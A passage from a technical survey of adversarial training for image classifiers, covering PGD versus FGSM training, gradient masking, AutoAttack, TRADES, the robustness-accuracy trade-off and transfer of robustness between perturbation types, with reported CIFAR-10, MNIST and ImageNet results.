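In an ℓ2 ball, PGD takes small steps along the gradient instead, and the projection shrinks any change that has become longer than ε.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255. The steps add up to 14/255, more than ε, so a coordinate that first moves in the wrong direction can still reverse. They trained only on attacked images, whereas the 2014 method weighted clean and attacked images equally.

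Misleading gradients affect PGD less than FGSM because PGD computes gradients at many points. It starts away from the original image and recomputes the gradient after every small step, so a bump in the loss surface next to that image has little effect.

Mądry and colleagues also argued that PGD is close to the strongest first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients. They took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each image. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the cube of allowed perturbations, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. If gradient-based searches all end at about the same loss, a network that resists PGD should resist other gradient attacks too. They presented this as a conjecture and acknowledged that there could be rare points with a much higher loss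 that such searches miss.

### Capacity and the CIFAR-10 comparison

The size of the network also matters. A robust classifier has to separate the whole cubes around the images, not just the images as an ordinary classifier does, and this can require a much more complicated boundary. On MNIST, the smallest networks could learn the ordinary task, but under PGD training they gave the same answer for every image.

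On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared three kinds of training on a standard residual network and on a version with layers ten times as wide. They tested every network at ε = 8/255:

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | FGSM after a random step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
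| Standard, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained networks look best when tested only with FGSM. Their accuracy is higher on FGSM examples than on clean images, as in label leaking, but it falls to zero under PGD, below that of the ordinary networks. The random first step, which had revealed the ImageNet network's weakness, does not reveal theirs. PGD training lowers clean accuracy more than FGSM training does, but it gives the networks real resistance to multi-step attacks. With wider layers, the PGD-trained network recovers most of the lost clean accuracy, rising from 79.4% to 87.3%, but gains only about two points under twenty-step PGD.

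One-step training can match multi-step training when the perturbation radius ε is small. Mądry and colleagues note that for smaller ε the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD. This fits the finding that the two kinds of training performed alike at ε = 0.005.

### The cost of more steps

Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Each weight update takes one gradient in ordinary training, two in FGSM training, and k + 1 in PGD training with k steps. Seven-step PGD training therefore takes eight gradients per update, four times as many as FGSM training. Mądry and colleagues used forty steps on MNIST, which takes 41.

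In *Efficient Two-Step Adversarial Defense for Deep Neural Networks*, Chang, He and Li (2018) considered multi-step training to require too much computation for large networks and datasets, and proposed a defence that needs only about two FGSM steps per image. The saving in computation was a strong reason to keep looking for a one-step method that worked.

### Gradient masking

The FGSM-trained networks are an example of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop being useful for finding adversarial examples that still exist. Black-box attacks can reveal masking by succeeding more often than attacks that use more information about the network. The wide FGSM-trained network in the table was 95.1% accurate against FGSM examples made with its own gradients, but only 53.7% accurate against those made on a separate, ordinary network.

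A defence's design can also cause masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. Seven relied on masking. Some contained operations with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and others ran such long chains of computation that the gradients vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and the other partially. They judged that PGD training did not rely on masking, and their attacks did not invalidate its reported results.

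One of the seven, thermometer encoding, shows how training against a weak attack can undermine a defence. It replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, so the ordinary input gradient is unavailable. Its designers built a substitute multi-step attack, trained against it and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. A PGD-trained network without the encoding kept 47% accuracy.

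They list five signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger ε does not make attacks more successful.

These signs can prove that something is wrong, but a defense that shows none of them may still be flawed. The FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks do not show the first sign, because PGD breaks them completely. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers had come to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not describe every case.

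Multi-step gradient attacks can fail to reveal gradient masking too. In *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020) used one-step training with a random start on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. At ε = 4/255, the networks looked fairly robust against fifty steps of PGD, with an average accuracy of 58%, but averaged 2% against SPSA. SPSA doesn't use the network's gradients and instead estimates the slope from its outputs at randomly shifted inputs.

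### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a standard test that needs no tuning for each new defence. They identified the fixed step size and the usual loss function as weaknesses of ordinary PGD.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising. After each halving it restarts from the point with the highest loss so far.

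The problem with the usual loss is that its gradient vanishes when the network is extremely confident. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its answers, but it can push the probability of the chosen label so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein therefore proposed a loss based on a ratio of score differences:

−(z_y − largest other score) / (largest score − third-largest score)

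Here z_y is the score of the true label. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. AutoAttack consists of:

- Auto-PGD with the usual loss;
- Auto-PGD with a version of the ratio loss that aims at nine wrong labels in turn;
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes, keeps those that help and uses no gradients.

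An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Using several attacks matters because a single one can fail badly. A 2020 CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues was 89.48% accurate under Auto-PGD with the usual loss and 0.00% accurate with the ratio loss. A model by Xiao and colleagues was at least 32.34% accurate under each gradient attack, 20.44% under Square Attack, and 18.50% under all four together.

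Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. All but one had lower accuracy than their original papers reported, 13 of them by more than ten points. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, so it was about as robust as they had reported. Several newer defences with higher reported scores turned out to be less robust than this network. Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about PGD was still slightly too optimistic, even for their own network, because better gradient attacks did exist. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

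## 2018 to 2026: what the training attack costs in clean accuracy

PGD training made CIFAR-10 networks more robust to attack, but it reduced the wide network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. In 2014, adversarial training had improved clean accuracy on MNIST. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that whether clean accuracy rises or falls depends partly on the amount of training data. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, because the attacked images acted as extra examples. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. On full datasets, a larger training ε meant lower clean accuracy.

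### One reliable coordinate and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues then constructed a problem in which no amount of data removes the conflict. The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 coordinates:

- x₁ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d coordinates is an independent Gaussian random number with mean ηy and variance 1.

With p₀ = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak coordinate matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations. A classifier that uses this average is 99.9% accurate, compared with 95% for one that uses only x₁.

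An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak coordinate by −2ηy. Their mean becomes −ηy, and the averaging classifier is right about 0.1% of the time. The classifier that uses x₁ alone remains 95% accurate, because changing the sign of x₁ would take a shift of more than 1.

Combining x₁ with the weak coordinates does not help, because the attack makes the weak coordinates look exactly as they would for the opposite label. An attacked example with y = +1 and x₁ = +1 therefore looks like a natural example with y = −1 whose x₁ happens to be wrong. Such natural examples make up 5% of their class, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy must classify most of them as −1, and it therefore misclassifies most of the matching attacked examples. To resist the attack, it has to follow x₁ whenever x₁ and the weak coordinates disagree. The weak coordinates then never change its prediction, so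 it loses the accuracy they provided.

In general, a classifier with clean error q has robust accuracy of at most

p₀ q / (1 − p₀)

when ε is at least 2η. With p₀ = 0.95 the bound is 19q, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%.

Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave them none. This makes the mechanism plausible for real images, but it does not show how much of the eight-point loss on CIFAR-10 comes from it.

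### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the conflict into a setting that the trainer can adjust. An attacker succeeds on an image either because the network already gets it wrong or because the network gets it right but the image lies within ε of the decision boundary. Hence

robust error = natural error + boundary error

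Their method, TRADES, has one term for each. With f(x) for the network's label probabilities, it minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Zhang and colleagues write the weight β as 1/λ. *SORA* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which searches for the worst δ with PGD-10 and sets β = 6 on CIFAR-10. The search starts from the image plus a little random noise, because the two predictions are identical at the image itself and the gradient there is zero.

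The attack in TRADES searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's prediction, without using the true label. A network that makes the same prediction for every image would reduce the second term of the loss to zero, so a very large β favours robustness no matter how much accuracy is lost.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the two extremes with a line cut into strips of width ε whose labels alternate. The perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can always push a point into the next strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error and a robust error of 50% each. Raising β moves the solution from the first classifier to the second.

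On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small residual network, at several values of β and tested it with twenty-step PGD at ε = 0.031:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β increases, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about four, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds only one point of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by two. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

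A wide network trained using TRADES with β = 1 had 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, both higher than the 87.30% and 47.04% of the PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues. Later tests with AutoAttack were less favourable to TRADES. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a wide network trained with TRADES had higher robust accuracy than one trained with PGD (52.76% against 51.94%) but lower clean accuracy (84.23% against 86.38%).

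### Separated classes and poor generalisation

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that image data do not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images with different labels. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.212, almost seven times the usual attack radius of 0.031. On MNIST it was 0.737, against a radius of 0.1. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it was 0.094, against a radius of 0.031, after they removed three faulty examples.

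If any two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class nearest to the input has 100% clean and robust accuracy. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it closer to its own class than to any other. This argument doesn't apply to the distribution from Tsipras and colleagues because its classes overlap, since x₁ sometimes disagrees with the label and Gaussian noise has no upper limit.

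The proof, however, depends on the distance to every possible image in a class, and a trainer has only a finite sample. The measurements show that a photograph of a cat is far from every dog in the training set, but not that it is close to any of the cats. A robust and accurate classifier may well exist without anyone being able to learn it from 50,000 pictures.

Yang and colleagues blame the loss of clean accuracy on current training methods, which generalise badly. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of test images. Under PGD-10, the figures were about 93% and 43.51%. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, improved both clean and robust accuracy for TRADES at β = 3 on SVHN. Clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%, so at least those networks had not reached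 any limit set by the data. For PGD training on CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, offer a different explanation based on training. They found that an attack changed a PGD-trained network's scores less on images where it succeeded than on images where it failed. They conclude that training puts too much weight on keeping scores unchanged on difficult images and leaves the decision boundary too close to them. The measurement alone does not prove this, since an image near the boundary needs only a small change in scores to be misclassified, whatever the reason it is there. Their remedy makes the scores change steadily along the path from the clean image to the attacked one. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.20% and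 AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 48.00%.

### More data

Extra images can help even without human labels, because the second term of TRADES does not use labels. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with robust self-training. An accurate, ordinary network first labels the extra images. The robust network then learns those labels, and training keeps its predictions on attacked versions of the images close to the ordinary network's predictions on the clean versions.

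The best evidence that extra data reduces the loss of clean accuracy is the RobustBench leader, which was trained with 300 million synthetic images. Its clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the leaderboard's ordinary reference model. The model's size also contributed, and the best ordinary models are more accurate than the reference, so some loss remains. But most of the eight points that PGD training lost in 2017 were evidently not inherent to CIFAR-10.

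### Resisting most perturbations instead of all

Another possibility is that the worst-case objective is too strict. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, require the classifier to be right on all but a small fraction of the perturbations in S. Their training method takes considerably less computation than adversarial training.

The weaker requirement removes the conflict in the example with p₀ = 0.95. If each weak coordinate moves by a random amount between −0.06 and 0.06, the changes nearly cancel, and the average typically shifts by about 0.0003. The average has a mean of 0.03, so the averaging classifier is still right almost every time. For the high-dimensional problems that Robey (2024) analyses in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, probabilistically robust classifiers match the clean performance of the best possible classifier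 and need no more data than ordinary training.

Whether probabilistic robustness is enough depends on the source of the perturbations, because sensor noise hits the rare failures only by chance, while an attacker searches for them. In the 2014 experiments, training on random noise left networks almost as vulnerable to FGSM as before. Probabilistic robustness avoids the trade-off by giving up protection against the perturbations that adversarial training was designed to resist.

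### Training at a larger radius

A trainer can also strengthen the attack by enlarging ε. Wang and colleagues did this to stop robust overfitting, a decline in robustness on test images late in training. In one PGD-trained network, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 47.51% at the best checkpoint to 42.31% at the end, while clean accuracy rose from 81.61% to 84.67%. Trainers usually cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, partway through training. Wang and colleagues argue that the smaller updates let the network memorise the attacked training images, so the attack becomes too weak for the network to learn anything useful from it.

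Their method, ReBAT, cuts the learning rate less sharply. It also uses weight averaging and keeps the current network's predictions close to those of the averaged one. This almost eliminated robust overfitting. An optional addition trains at a larger radius after the learning rate falls. Wang and Liu repeated the comparison with a radius of 10/255 in that later phase. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at the best checkpoint, with every test at 8/255:

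| Comparison | Clean, trained at 8/255 | Clean, larger radius | AutoAttack, trained at 8/255 | AutoAttack, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Liu, PreActResNet-18 | 82.09% | 77.57% | 50.72% | 50.91% |
| Wang and colleagues, PreActResNet-18 | 81.86% | 78.71% | 51.13% | 51.49% |
| Wang and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.25% | 81.65% | 54.78% | 54.80% |

The larger radius lowered clean accuracy by three to five points and raised robust accuracy by less than half a point. The robust gain was larger, at one point, when Wang and Liu tested with twenty-step PGD. The larger radius may help more against attacks at 10/255, which these tests do not measure. Wang and colleagues also tried training at 16/255 and found that it reduced robustness even against attacks at 8/255.

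### Conflicting gradients

Some researchers look for the cause in the weight updates. Many methods add the gradient of the clean loss, g_c, to the gradient of the loss on attacked images, g_a. If the two point in opposite directions, they partly cancel. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, found that this conflict grows with the radius of the training attack. Their method, CA-AT, sets a target γ for the cosine of the angle between the update and g_c, and then applies one of two rules to each batch:

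- If the cosine between g_a and g_c is above γ, it updates the weights with g_c alone.
- Otherwise, it adds just enough of g_c to g_a for the cosine between the sum and g_c to equal γ.

For example, if the two gradients have equal length and are perpendicular, and γ = 0.8, the update is g_a + 1.33 g_c. CA-AT adds more of the clean gradient when the two gradients conflict more.

With a ResNet-18, CA-AT raised clean accuracy from 82.39% to 86.59% and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 47.03% to 74.42%. The PGD result is suspicious because accuracy fell only to 70.33% when the test radius grew fourfold to 32/255, although so large a radius should make the attack far more successful. Gradient masking could explain this. Auto-PGD lowered accuracy further, to 63.01% at 8/255 and 44.55% at 32/255. Both figures are still higher than the comparison network's 39.96% and 15.89%, but the size of the real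 gain is uncertain.

Reducing the conflict between the gradients does not always improve accuracy. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) studied a loss that pulls the hidden values for clean and attacked images together. They changed it to move only the attacked values, so that it could no longer corrupt the clean ones. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the cosine between this loss's gradient and the classification gradient rose from 0.06 to 0.68, but clean accuracy fell from 82.93% to 82.47% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.50% to 45.21%. Accuracy improved only when they also gave clean and attacked images separate batch normalisation, the layers that rescale hidden values using averages over a batch. Clean accuracy then reached 85.51% and AutoAttack accuracy 49.30%.

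*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) goes further and subtracts some of the clean gradient. It combines the clean gradient with two gradients from attacked images, one of which is computed after also shifting the weights to raise the loss, a technique called AWP. For each batch, it takes a small trial step along each gradient, measures the effect on the attacked images, and picks the mixture that should improve performance on them most. The clean gradient soon gets a negative coefficient in nearly every batch. The combined update usually still lowers the clean loss, because the other two gradients point partly in the same direction as the clean gradient.

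On CIFAR-100, mild subtraction raised clean accuracy by 3.84 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 1.75 points over AWP alone. With stronger subtraction on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 83.75% to 79.77% and AutoAttack accuracy from 51.25% to 49.96%. Accuracy under twenty-step PGD, however, rose from 56.51% to 59.23%.

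## 2019 to 2026: how robustness to one perturbation type affects another

Most of the tests so far attacked a network with the type of perturbation it was trained on, but a real attacker can choose another type. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) asked whether one classifier can resist several types at once and proved that it cannot for one simple problem.

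### Mutually exclusive perturbations

Take two perturbation types and measure a classifier's error rate under the worst change of each. Tramèr and Boneh call the types mutually exclusive if the average of the two error rates is at least 1/C for every possible classifier, where C is the number of labels. With two labels the threshold is one half, which a classifier can reach by ignoring its input. (With more labels, 1/C is below the error rate of guessing, so the definition makes most sense for two.)

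Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied a classification problem from Tsipras and colleagues in which one coordinate, x₁, reliably predicts the label y, and many others predict it weakly, each with mean ηy. They proved that no classifier for this problem can be robust to both ℓ∞ changes of up to 2η and ℓ1 changes of up to 2.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak coordinates with η = 0.02, and x₁ matches the label 95% of the time. One classifier predicts the sign of the sum of the weak coordinates. For the label +1, the sum has mean 200 and standard deviation 100, so the classifier is right 97.7% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker who lowers every weak coordinate by 0.04 moves the mean to −200, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can change the sum by at most 2, so accuracy barely changes.

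The classifier that uses only x₁ withstands the ℓ∞ attack, as before, but the ℓ1 attacker can apply the whole perturbation budget to x₁ and reverse its value.

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞ attack, 0.04 | ℓ1 attack, 2 | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weak coordinates | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 49.9% |
| x₁ alone | 95% | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Always the same answer | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

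No combination of the coordinates can beat 50% in the last column. An ℓ∞ attack on an example with label +1 leaves x₁ unchanged and makes the weak coordinates typical of −1. An ℓ1 attack on an example with label −1 reverses x₁ and leaves the weak coordinates unchanged. Both attacks therefore produce the same kind of input, with x₁ typical of +1 and weak coordinates typical of −1, but any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. A classifier's accuracies under these two attacks thus add up to exactly 100%, and better attacks can only lower the total.

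The result depends on the radii as well as the norms. Tramèr and Boneh also consider an ℓ∞ radius of 1.5η and an ℓ1 radius of 3, with x₁ right 97.7% of the time. They use the sign of

3 · sign(x₁) + η · (sum of the weak coordinates)

With the numbers above, the second term averages 4 for the label +1, so the score is usually about 7. The ℓ∞ attacker can lower the second term by 6. The ℓ1 attacker can also lower the score by about 6 by reversing x₁, but then can barely change the rest. Either attack leaves an average score of about 1 with a standard deviation of 2, and about two thirds of the examples are still classified correctly under either attack. A modest cut in the ℓ∞ radius makes useful robustness to both types possible, even with a larger ℓ1 budget.

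### Rotations and translations

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for ℓ∞ changes and small movements of the image. They arrange the coordinates in a grid and let the reliable coordinate, x₁, vary somewhat around the label's value. The weak coordinates all follow the same distribution, so rearranging them makes no difference, and a spatial attacker's only useful option is to move x₁ to one of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49.

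A classifier that ignores all 49 positions and sums the remaining weak coordinates is unaffected by the movement, but an ℓ∞ attack defeats it. A classifier that relies on x₁ withstands the ℓ∞ attack, but the spatial attacker can move x₁ to a neighbouring position and replace it with a weak coordinate that happens to point to the wrong label. The result looks almost like a natural example whose reliable coordinate has the opposite sign.

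The two types are nearly mutually exclusive, since the average error of any classifier is at least

1/2 − O(1/√N)

where the second term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as N grows. For N = 49, at least 200 weak coordinates and η equal to 2 divided by the square root of their number, Tramèr and Boneh estimated the bound numerically. Separate classifiers can keep the error below 10% against each type, but no single classifier can bring the average much below 42.5%.

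Both theorems show that a conflict can come from the data, in which case no larger network or better training method would remove it. They do not show that photographs have this structure. The toy problem puts all the information that survives an ℓ∞ attack into one number, which an ℓ1 attacker can reverse within its budget, whereas the evidence that a picture shows a cat is spread over many pixels. The toy classes also overlap, unlike the CIFAR-10 classes, which Yang and colleagues found to be well separated. Tramèr and Boneh accept that their distributions are much simpler than real data. They suggest that networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that share some properties with the weak coordinates.

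### CIFAR-10 networks trained on one type

Tramèr and Boneh then trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, each against a single perturbation type. They used an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, half the usual radius, and an ℓ1 radius of 2000/255, or about 7.8. The spatial attack rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels. The last two columns give union accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every listed perturbation type. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

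| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Spatial | Union of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | Union of ℓ∞ and spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.9% | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | – | 53.1% | – |
| Spatial | 94.9% | 0.0% | – | 82.5% | – | 0.0% |

The ℓ∞-trained network is 71.0% accurate against ℓ∞ attacks, but only 8.7% accurate when the attacker can also rotate and shift the image. Spatial training protects very well against rotations and shifts and hardly reduces clean accuracy, but gives no protection against ℓ∞ changes.

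The ℓ1-trained network does better than the theorem might suggest. It still classifies more than half of the images correctly under either attack, even though it was never trained on ℓ∞ changes. The ℓ1 ball used in training does not contain these changes, since moving all 3,072 values by 4/255 gives an ℓ1 length of 48, about six times the training radius. So transfer between norms can be substantial, and can be much better in one direction than in the other.

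Low scores in this table are also weaker evidence of a conflict between perturbation types than they may appear. A network can fail on rotations because its training didn't require it to handle them, even if it could have learned to resist both types. An ordinary network scores close to zero on every attack, so training had little robustness to destroy. Distinguishing a conflict from a lack of transfer requires training a network on both types.

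### Thresholds on MNIST

On MNIST, a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.3 had 91.1% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, but only 12.1% against ℓ1 attacks of radius 10 and 11.3% against ℓ2 attacks of radius 2. An ordinary network scored 12.4% and 8.5% against the same ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Against ℓ∞ attacks, the ℓ1-trained network scored 0.0% and the ℓ2-trained network scored 0.4%.

The ℓ∞-trained network looked much more robust under gradient attacks than under gradient-free ones. It kept 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD, compared with 74.7% for the network trained on ℓ2 PGD, but a gradient-free attack that used only the network's answers reduced its accuracy to 14.0%. For ℓ1, its accuracy was 66.9% under the gradient attack and 15.0% under the gradient-free one.

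Tramèr and Boneh found the cause in the network's first layer, where a few filters compute

ReLU(α(x − 0.3)) or ReLU(α(x − 0.7))

for a pixel value x and a positive constant α. They work as thresholds:

1. Nearly every MNIST pixel is 0 or 1. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 or lower a white one to 0.7.
2. Neither change crosses a threshold, so no filter switches on or off. The loss surface is flat but smooth, and ℓ∞ PGD works properly on it.
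3. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker may change a few pixels by much more than 0.3, which would switch filters on and could change the answer.
4. At a black pixel, however, these filters output zero and have zero gradient. The gradient therefore gives no hint of which pixels are worth raising, and PGD spends its budget badly.

This is gradient masking, but unlike in FGSM-trained networks, where masking hid weaknesses to the perturbation set used in training, the ℓ∞ robustness here is real. The masking affects only attacks in other norms, so ℓ1 or ℓ2 results for an ℓ∞-trained network can be badly wrong if they rest on gradient attacks alone. The masking also depends on MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels. On CIFAR-10, gradient attacks alone reduced the ℓ∞-trained network's ℓ1 accuracy to below 20%.

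### Transfer on ImageNet

Results at a single radius per type can mislead, because one attack may be stronger than the other. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, therefore trained and tested networks over a wide range of radii. They used full-size photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and five types of attack. The first three were ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1. The fourth changes the frequency coefficients that JPEG files store, and the fifth, elastic deformation, moves each pixel's content a short distance in a smooth pattern.

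Training on other perturbation types protected against mild warping, but leaving out the weak elastic attacks made it look as though there was almost no protection against warping. Elastic training transferred poorly to the other types. At the larger elastic radii, it generally improved accuracy against strong warping but reduced accuracy against all four other types. This drop is better evidence of a conflict than a low score alone, because it shows that training on one type took away robustness to the others.

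Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, extended the comparison to eight attacks and 48 adversarially trained networks. The new attacks add fog, snowflakes or a striped texture called Gabor noise, and adjust the pattern to cause errors. To compare attacks of different strength, they define a score for each type:

score = 100 × (network's accuracy, summed over six attack sizes) / (best accuracy from training on that attack, summed over the same sizes)

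A score near 100 means the network does about as well against an attack as networks trained for that attack. The last column below averages the scores for six attack types that neither ℓ∞ nor ℓ2 training used: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor. Radii are in brightness steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Six unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
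| ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, ε = 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Training on norm-bounded changes helps against quite different attacks. But raising the ℓ∞ radius from 4 to 16 improved the ℓ∞ score by 17 points while making the network worse on attack types not seen in training. Testing only with ℓ∞ attacks would have shown only the improvement. Kang and colleagues conclude that at large radii the network fits ℓ∞ changes too closely. The fall in clean accuracy cannot fully explain the decline, because ℓ2 training at the largest radius lowered clean accuracy even further without reducing the score on the unseen types.

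ℓ2 training was the better general choice in these experiments. It gave up some ℓ∞ robustness and did better on the unseen types, even at similar clean accuracy. Elastic training again had a narrow effect. As its radius rose from 2 to 8, its elastic score rose from 68 to 91 and its ℓ∞ score fell from 37 to 31. Even 31 is far above the ordinary network's 7.3, so warping does teach a network something about ℓ∞ changes. That seems to contradict the 0.0% of the spatially trained CIFAR-10 network, but these scores include very weak ℓ∞ attacks of one or two brightness steps.

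A model can gain some protection against unseen attacks without training on any attack. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which blends random alterations of each image, scored 23.2 on the six unseen types, compared with 13.2 for the same network without AugMix. This gain is much smaller than that from ℓ2 training, but AugMix also slightly improved accuracy on clean images.

### Colour, weather and other semantic changes

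Researchers often call changes such as fog, warping and colour shifts semantic perturbations. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) considered 21 attacks: the three norm-bounded ones, 17 semantic ones and one based on a model of human perception. They started with a CIFAR-10 network already trained on ℓ∞ attacks, fine-tuned it for three epochs (passes through the data) on each attack in turn, and measured how its accuracy against the other attacks changed.

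Norm-bounded training improved robustness to most semantic attacks, while most semantic training reduced norm-bounded robustness. Averaged over the eleven attacks in the detailed results, accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points after ℓ∞ training and 5.3 points after ℓ1 training. It fell by 10.8 points after training on a wood-grain pattern and by 9.0 points after JPEG training. Gabor training was an exception among the semantic types, raising the average by 6.5 points and improving robustness to norm-bounded attacks too. Training against one norm did not always help against another, as ℓ2 training lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by 10.5 points.

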